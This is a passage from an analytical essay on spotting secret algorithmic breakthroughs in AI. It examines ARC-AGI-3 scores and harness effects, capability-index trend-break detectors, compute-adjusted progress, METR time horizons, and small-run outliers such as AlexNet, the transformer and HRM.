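where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text gives the same maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an AI finishes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 100 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.04. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 15, or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

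ARC Prize set the baseline by paying ordinary people to play. Ten people tried each game, and h is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under the launch rules and 0.50% in the revised paper a month later.

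When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A perfect score requires finishing every game about as efficiently as the successful players did, which probably very few people could do.

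### The rise in 2026

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness adds the developer's features for managing long conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.50% |
| March to July | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Standard | 0.43% |
| March to July | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Standard | 1.5% |
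| March to July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider's | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 20 times as high as a model OpenAI had released three months earlier. He extrapolated from that increase and predicted that AI would master the test by the end of the year. His forecast, based on public data, was fairly good but too cautious.

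ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% in November. The list has no column for the harness, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 62.7%. Progress was also uneven, with an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

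ARC Prize had expected AI to solve the games but to need many more actions than people. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a leading model works out a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Most of the rise therefore came from working out more games, and much less of it from playing familiar ones in fewer actions.

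A model can finish a game in few actions and still use a lot of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The score measures how much experience of each game the model needed, but not how much inference compute it used or what it had learned in training.

### Better learning, practice or a better harness

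The effect of the harness is the easiest to measure, because the same model can play in both the standard harness and the provider's. Switching to the provider's harness added 37 points to Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 96.7% there with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

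According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects software that contains knowledge of the test. Such software can produce impressive results that mean little. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the rest. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

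The developers of Strands Agents, a general toolkit for building AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the official test. If that result holds up, much of the ability was already there in July. However, the figure is the developers' own, and ARC Prize has shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Some of the improvement came from the models themselves, because scores also rose between models that used the same harness. In the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With the company's preferred settings, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, even though Astra played the harder, private games.

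Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from practice on the published games. It was the first leading Anthropic model whose developers could have seen those games while they trained it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared its result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, level with Anthropic's Fable 5, although ARC Prize put models of the Fable class at only around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in an unusual way.

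Stating the rules before the first move is a sign of strong priors. In Chollet's terms, the model needed little experience because it already had most of the solution, and the ARC-AGI-3 score does not correct for that advantage. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one easy game and one bad result prove little, and that Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games too. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most likely, Opus 5's reasoning improved generally and targeted training made the gain on ARC-AGI-3 look larger.

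It is also unclear which skill the games test. ARC Prize concluded from the Duke result that models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends more on perception than on planning. If so, a model could score much higher by learning to read grids without getting better at learning other things.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

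| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Better harness | Older models gain about as much as new ones when they use it |
| Targeted training | The gain shrinks on new games by other designers, and models often know the rules before exploring |
| Better learning | The gain persists on games with unfamiliar rules, and models adapt quickly when the rules change |
| More compute | Scores follow the earlier relationship between compute and performance |

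The last row matters most for compute tracking. None of these scores comes with a figure for the model's training compute, so the scores alone cannot show whether extra compute fully explains a jump.

Three rival companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, from early September to early November. A secret idea at one company would normally take longer to spread, so the timing fits better with several companies working towards the same public target, although they could also have made the same discovery independently.

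### Learning language from a small body of text

A more direct way to measure sample efficiency is to fix the amount of training data and see how well developers' models perform. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers chose the larger figure because a child hears at most about that many words by age 13. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

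The first winner, ELC-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85% of the time, compared with about 84% for Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The majority view of human judges matched the test's answers 96% of the time. ELC-BERT was clearly behind Llama 2 on a broader set of language tasks. The grammar result shows that a model can learn much of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child encounters, but it is little evidence of knowledge or reasoning. The comparison with children is also loose, because children can see, touch and ask questions.

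Entrants can gain some data efficiency by using more compute. In the 2024 contest, the organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to do better, even though all had the same limit on data. From 2025 they limited models to ten passes through the text. Training a model with 100 million parameters under that limit takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly half an hour on one H100, so almost any university could repeat the winning run.

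Other researchers have removed the limit on compute to test how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained several models separately on repeated passes through 200 million tokens, with much stronger safeguards against memorisation, and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with enough compute, this method would match their baseline recipe with about a fifth of the data. NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that started in early 2026, fixes the data at 100 million tokens and sets no limit on compute. Its organisers soon reported matching a standard recipe with a tenth of the data.

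These gains are real, but they come from replacing data with extra computation, so they differ from the breakthroughs that compute tracking would miss. A large reduction in data with no increase in compute, on tasks the entrants had not seen, would be more worrying. Contest organisers would also have to rule out distillation from a larger model, because an entrant could benefit from the larger model's data without that data being counted.

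### Learning games from two hours of play

Atari 100k, an older test, shows how a large gain in sample efficiency can have limited consequences. It gives an AI system 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, or about two hours of play per game. Researchers compare the system's scores with those of a person who has had a similar amount of practice. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced this limit in 2019, when most systems needed weeks of simulated play.

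In 2021, EfficientZero reached 109% of the human score on the median game and 194% on average. It performed close to the level of DQN, an earlier system, but used 500 times less experience. It did this by learning a model of each game and practising inside that model, which took more computation for every real action.

EfficientZero's 500-fold gain in sample efficiency was an important advance in reinforcement learning, and it would look like a breakthrough to anyone tracking that measure. But it did not lead quickly to systems that could learn unrelated tasks as people do. EfficientZero was trained separately on each game and carried nothing over to the next. A gain on only one family of tasks therefore deserves much less weight than a smaller gain across several.

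### Learning after training has ended

People keep learning throughout their working lives, while most deployed models have fixed parameters. Continual learning means acquiring new skills over time without losing old ones. If a model could learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, much as Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to do, its abilities could grow without a large training run.

Some tests measure what a model can learn from material in its prompt. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and must translate new ones. A person who studied the same material scored 57.0 out of 100 when translating into Kalamang, and the best model in the original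 study scored 45.8. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 had reached about the human learner's level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. This is a limited form of continual learning, because the lessons last for only one game and the process relies on notes or stored reasoning.

A stronger test would give a system a long series of related jobs, with feedback after each. StreamBench, which Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, partly does this by measuring whether language agents improve over a sequence of tasks. Testers would compare the system with an identical copy that is reset before each job. If the experienced system improves steadily relative to the reset copy, keeps its old skills and does better on new kinds of jobs, it has learned something general. Testers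 would also need to report how much compute it used and whether the improvement came from changed parameters or from a growing file of notes.

### How much weight the sign deserves

Outsiders can run most of these tests cheaply. Running Astra on a full set of ARC-AGI-3 games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings, and a BabyLM model costs almost nothing to train. The main difficulty is getting access to the models. ARC Prize had so little time with Opus 5 that it tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort. A developer can run the same sort of test on an unfinished model months earlier and keep the result private.

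A fixed test also becomes less useful as scores approach its maximum. AI systems struggled with ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but they passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months and reached the ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. These tests can no longer detect a further jump by the leading models, although they could still show that a small developer had suddenly caught up.

Even a fresh test would miss some breakthroughs. For example, an idea that lets chips do the same calculations in a tenth of the time would make training much cheaper but leave sample efficiency unchanged. There are also too few past cases to estimate a false-alarm rate. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose when reasoning models arrived, a huge gain on Atari 100k had narrow effects, and it is still unclear what the ARC-AGI-3 result means. A sudden rise in scores on one learning test is a good reason to investigate, but weak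 evidence of a breakthrough by itself.

A government institute could improve its odds of detecting a breakthrough by keeping its own unpublished games and replacing them regularly. The cost would be manageable. ARC Prize recorded 2,893 attempts by human players, or roughly $37,000 in fees at about $13 each, though designing the games costs more. On the day a new model came out, the institute could run it and several older models in the same harness. If only the new model did well on games that nobody could have practised, the institute would need to find out how much compute had gone into it.

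## Breaks in the trend of benchmark scores

A jump on one test may only show that developers trained their models for it, as some may have done with ARC-AGI-3. Training for dozens of tests is harder, so analysts also combine many benchmarks into one series and look for a trend break, meaning a lasting change in its slope.

In simulations, the best-documented detector finds a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raises a false alarm in more than a third of the runs where the pace stays the same. Even when a break is real, its cause is uncertain, because more compute, longer reasoning and better training data can all change the trend in the same way as a new idea.

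### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues built the capability score behind their estimate of algorithmic progress from a simple model of test results:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The parameter α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

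GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope (α) of 2, the formula gives scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. If α is 5, it gives 12% and 96%. The same improvement in capability adds 48 points on one benchmark and 84 on the other, so a large jump on a single benchmark is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

Different models have taken different tests, so the method relies on overlap. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Comparing their results on test 2 gives an estimate of how far apart the models are, which helps to estimate how much harder test 3 is than test 1. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They then used a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced all the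 scores at once. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change any predicted score, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

This calculation uses neither release dates nor compute. Even so, the frontier (the best capability score so far) rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Dropping random groups of benchmarks hardly changed the result.

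Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Globaia, a group that charts data on AI, the highest score rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

One objection is that these units have no natural meaning. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the same is true of the index, "twice as fast" partly reflects how the analysts constructed the scale.

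Time horizons, which are measured in ordinary units of time, offer a partial check on the capability scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The capability score explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This makes the scale more credible, although using the logarithm is again a choice about what counts as equal progress.

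### Fitting a line with two slopes

To find an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the frontier, estimating both the date of the bend and the slope on each side. They flag an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one.

The detector was tested on simulated data, where the correct answer was known. In a typical simulation, 600 models and 30 benchmarks appear over ten years, each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and capability starts to grow twice as fast at the beginning of 2027. When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected every model, the detector found the change within two to three months.

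Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. A secret method would probably appear first in one company's models, so the slower detection time is more relevant. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to find.

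When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the detector still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. One likely reason is that three months provide little evidence. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier gains about 0.14 units in that time, and doubling the pace would add only another 0.14. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are 0.14 units apart, so one unusually strong release can look like the start of a new trend.

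On real data, the line bends in April 2024, when its slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold for an alarm, so the detector would have missed the break that analysts now usually associate with reasoning models. In their blog post on the method, Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations may be more gradual than a line with one bend can show.

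Later analyses agree that progress sped up, but the size of the change depends on how they divide the data. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. When Epoch AI separated models by type, it found a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. That ratio of 2.3 would have passed the threshold.

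Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated the process with later dates. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests showed strong evidence of acceleration. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth measure, WeirdML, which is based on unusual machine learning tasks.

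Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on the three accelerating measures. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted them almost as well. The difference matters because a single break suggests one new method, while a smooth curve suggests that many improvements are adding up.

### What one alarm is worth

To illustrate what these false-alarm rates mean in practice, suppose that 5% of the periods an observer checks contain a real acceleration and that the detector catches 90% of them. Ho and colleagues did not publish a detection rate, so the 90% is an assumption, and the near miss in 2024 suggests it may be too high. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 would contain an acceleration, and the detector would catch 45 of them.

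| False-alarm rate | Real accelerations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 45 | 133 | 25% |
| 38% | 45 | 361 | 11% |
| 54% | 45 | 513 | 8% |

An institute that checked every three months would investigate roughly three false alarms every two years, assuming the average false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector only to decide what to investigate.

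The 5% is roughly what the ECI's short history suggests, though a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. Epoch AI's data go back to December 2021, or about 20 quarters, and most analysts would count one clear acceleration in the frontier during that time.

Other technologies have a longer record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, describes a survey of nearly 40 technological trends. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. They found ten events that equaled more than a century of progress on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, even though the researchers had chosen many of the trends because they expected to find jumps.

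With a base rate of 0.1% a year, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would be real. That share is probably too low, because a jump worth a century of progress is much more extreme than a doubling of the pace. The survey is more useful as a warning against assuming that sudden leaps are common.

A second sign would help if its errors had different causes. Suppose it appears in 80% of periods with a real acceleration and 20% of periods without one. If both signs appear, the probability of a real acceleration rises from 11% to about 33%. Another benchmark series would add much less, because it would cover the same models and often similar tasks.

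### Subtracting the effect of compute

An acceleration may only mean that developers have started to use more chips. Rearranging the equation that links capability to training compute gives the part that compute does not explain:

b = C − k × log F

Here F is training compute, and k, the effect of extra compute, averages 0.168. A sudden rise in b is better evidence of algorithmic progress than a sudden rise in C. However, the calculation requires F, and developers of the leading closed models often don't disclose it.

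Suppose a company's new model scores 0.40 units higher than its last one. The table shows what that implies for different increases in training compute.

| Increase in training compute | Capability explained by compute | Rise in b | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 10.8× |
| 5× | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.2× |
| 10× | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.1× |

The result could be a major advance or none, because the implied gain depends on both the compute estimate and the value of k. Any error in the compute estimate changes the gain by the same factor, so an estimate that is three times too low makes the gain look three times too large. Epoch's most speculative estimates may be off by a factor of 31. For a fivefold increase in compute, the implied gain is 1.5× with LLaMA 2's k and 5.6× with LLaMA 3.1's.

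In a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member noted that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The formula therefore works best for open models, where a secret breakthrough is least likely.

Comparing two models released close together can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The difference probably reflects how the two companies chose to spend their compute, but Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could read it as a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

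The formula also assumes that k stays the same. A method like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, would change k as well as b. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to measure this.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that benchmark scores had been rising faster since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could not have ruled out that cause from public figures.

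### Other causes of a steeper line

Even with perfect compute figures, b would include everything that raises scores without adding training compute, most obviously inference compute. When a model has results from several test settings, Ho and colleagues use the best result. A model that can reason for longer may therefore score higher on their capability scale even if its training compute has not changed.

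Testers can remove part of this effect by making a model answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra this way and estimated that its time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier predicted that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The result is far ahead of that forecast and longer written reasoning cannot explain it, which makes it one of the more interesting recent signs of an algorithmic breakthrough. However, a larger training run might explain it, and Astra scored so close to the maximum that the plausible range is 8 minutes to an hour.

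Better data can also raise b, but the gain may come from thousands of small improvements instead of one idea. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's analysis focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have focused less on training for such conditions. Its lack of acceleration suggests that the gains were partly specific to certain kinds of work, but the evidence is weak because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

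Ho and colleagues tested for preparation directly. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported a score with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first set. Chance could easily explain this difference, but it is nearly as large as the extra 0.14 units that a doubled pace of progress would add in three months. Steady preparation would not change the slope much, but a sudden increase could trigger a false alarm.

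Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI when it adds models or tests, which can move earlier scores by a few points. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that seven newly tracked benchmarks would feed into the index.

OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025. At 14 points a year, the frontier should have reached about 169 by November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month. The extra 5 points equal about four months of progress at that rate. They may mark the start of a steeper trend, or they may come from one strong model or from comparing scores calculated at different times. Later releases will help settle this if analysts take all the scores from the same edition of the index.

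### The ceiling on METR's time horizons

Time horizons would be a useful second series because their units are easy to understand. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the original series. It left out some older models because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the testing software. Globaia's version of the data shows the horizon doubling every 129 days from 2023 onwards.

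*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute, but that once it takes a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. If this is right, a steep slope may partly reflect a shift in how developers use compute, and growth should slow even if the quality of new ideas doesn't change.

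METR's current tasks are too easy to test this prediction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. By April, the leading model's time horizon had reached about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When Globaia updated its page in November, its chart still ended in April. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that new models may not be measured for some time, or at all.

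At a doubling every 129 days, the time horizon would have grown from 17 hours in April to about 57 hours by mid-November. At twice that pace, it would have reached about 190 hours. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure either figure. Until METR has longer tasks, the time horizon cannot be used to confirm or rule out a recent break.

### An alarm at five times the trend

Requiring a much larger acceleration is one way to reduce false alarms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed an alarm for when progress runs at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. The proposal was intended as a minimum standard for AI-driven acceleration that fits the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The measurement would also respond to an algorithmic breakthrough, whether people or AI systems had found it.

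The calculation uses the scores and release dates of two leading models from the same company:

rate = (new score − old score) / years between releases

The observer divides this rate by the company's earlier trend. If the company releases models less than three months apart, the observer goes back to an older model. Anterola and colleagues chose the ECI for the scores because METR's tasks were nearly saturated.

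The method did not trigger an alarm for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the alarm threshold of 5 times the earlier trend. Comparing Mythos with the more recent Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29, which is also below the threshold.

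Random error would rarely cause a false alarm at this level. At Anthropic's earlier trend, scores rise about 4 points in three months, while the alarm requires a rise of about 20. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 extends about 1.6 points either side of its score. A large change in the tests or the harness could still distort the result.

The drawback is that the alarm misses important changes. Anterola and colleagues show that a company would get 12 months ahead of its trend by running at either five times its normal pace for three months or twice its normal pace for a year. The second case would never trigger the alarm, and neither would an acceleration like that of 2024.

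The alarm is also triggered only after a more capable model exists. A developer could delay it further by postponing a release, because a longer gap lowers the calculated rate. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to look at models before release. They accept that the rate alone cannot show what caused an acceleration, but argue that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause.

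Whether the recent acceleration at Anthropic counts as a break depends heavily on the data and the threshold. In METR's analysis, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. He also thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate.

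The central estimates for both accelerations, 1.95 in 2024 and 1.9 at Anthropic, are just below Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2. Both would exceed a threshold of 1.5, but that threshold would also produce more false alarms than the 38% they found at 2.

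## High scores from small training runs

Alarms based on benchmark trends depend on leading models, so they can't detect a new method until a large company uses it in its best system. The method may show up earlier in a small training run that scores far above other systems trained with similar compute.

The breakthroughs of AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017 first appeared as high scores from training runs on hardware a university could afford. But many less important results look similar. In 2025, two very small models outscored much larger ones on ARC-AGI, and later tests showed they could solve only puzzles they had been trained for. When developers publish their code, an outsider can often check such a result for a few hundred dollars.

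### Plotting score against compute

The sign is easiest to see on a graph of test score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Models built with similar methods form a rising band, and a model with a much better method sits above it. Suppose the band runs from 40% at 10^20 FLOP to 60% at 10^22 FLOP. A new model that scores 60% with 10^20 FLOP is 20 points above the band. The horizontal distance from the new model to the band is its compute-equivalent gain, in this case 100×.

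The band has to consist of recent models, because ordinary progress can look dramatic when a new model is compared with an old one. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that does much better than GPT-3 on a broad exam-style test called MMLU, although the two used about the same training compute. GPT-3 was five years older, and the difference works out at an ordinary 2–5× a year.

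Small runs are often easier to place on the graph than large ones, because researchers usually publish the model's size and the amount of data. Finding a good comparison is harder. Few people train small models with the best current methods just to provide a baseline, so a new result may look impressive only because the nearby results on the graph come from old or badly tuned models.

### AlexNet

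In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters, and reached 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

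"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) trained each network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games. At 30% utilisation, that comes to about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 would finish in 19 minutes. The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of several of these networks, but even a single one had an error rate of about 18%, far below the other teams' rates.

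That autumn, an observer could have ruled out several mundane explanations for the winning score. The organisers kept the test answers secret. Some networks in the winning entry had trained on extra images, but without them the team's error rate was still only 16.4%, and its lead was about four times the previous year's improvement. The observer could reasonably have concluded that neural networks trained on graphics cards had overtaken the standard approach to image recognition. Dan Cireșan and colleagues had provided an earlier hint in 2011, when they used similar networks to win a contest on recognising traffic signs.

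A graph of score against compute would have added little, because AlexNet may well have used more computation than its rivals, which relied on image features designed by hand. AlexNet mattered because it showed that a decades-old type of network could use extra computation and data to become more accurate, though the result didn't show that the same would be true of language.

### The transformer

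The transformer is a better test of the graph because Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published estimates of training compute next to their scores. They tested it on English-to-German translation, scored by BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches human translations. The main rivals were Google's recurrent system, GNMT, and Facebook's ConvS2S.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | BLEU score |
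|---|---|---|
| GNMT, ensemble | 1.8 × 10^20 | 26.3 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 7.7 × 10^19 | 26.4 |
| ConvS2S, single model | 9.6 × 10^18 | 25.2 |
| Transformer, base | 3.3 × 10^18 | 27.3 |
| Transformer, big | 2.3 × 10^19 | 28.4 |

The base transformer beat the best earlier result with about 1/23 of the compute. Part of that difference comes from comparing one model with an ensemble, which uses much more compute to gain a point or so. Against a single ConvS2S model, the base transformer used about a third of the compute and scored two points higher. The big transformer trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight P100s.

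In June 2017, an observer could have concluded from "Attention Is All You Need" that the transformer translated better than older networks and took less compute to train. The paper also reported good results on analysing English grammar, which suggested that the method was not limited to translation. It didn't show that the advantage would grow with scale, because it didn't compare transformers with older networks across a range of sizes.

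That comparison needed little compute. The small-scale tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, or a little under four hours on the machine Google's team used. A university could have measured the steeper slope in 2017, a year before OpenAI's first GPT model and three years before GPT-3. The sign was public and correct, but nobody at the time published the experiment needed to show how much it mattered.

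### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters. After training on about 1,000 puzzles, HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some well-known language models thousands of times its size. Sapient credited a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details. Posts about the paper on X drew more than 4 million views.

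ARC Prize reran the code on puzzles that Sapient could not have seen, at a computing cost of about $350. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The fall from 41% on the public set to 32% was on the high side of normal, perhaps because the hidden puzzles are harder. A model that had merely fitted the public set would probably have dropped to 10% or less, so the result was real.

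Researchers then changed one part at a time, a procedure called ablation, to find out what produced the score:

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | About 5 points lower |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Roughly doubles |
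| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, without 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

Most of the gain came from a loop in which the model takes its previous answer as input and improves it. The loop mattered more during training than during testing, and the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little.

ARC Prize concluded that HRM was in effect learning each test puzzle separately. HRM trained on the worked examples in each evaluation puzzle, though not on the answers it would have to give. Each altered copy of a puzzle had its own identification number, and HRM received only this number and the input grid when it answered. It therefore had to store the rule for each puzzle during training, and it could not solve a puzzle whose number was new. An earlier system that also learned each test puzzle separately, without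 any other training, had scored 21%.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and its successors

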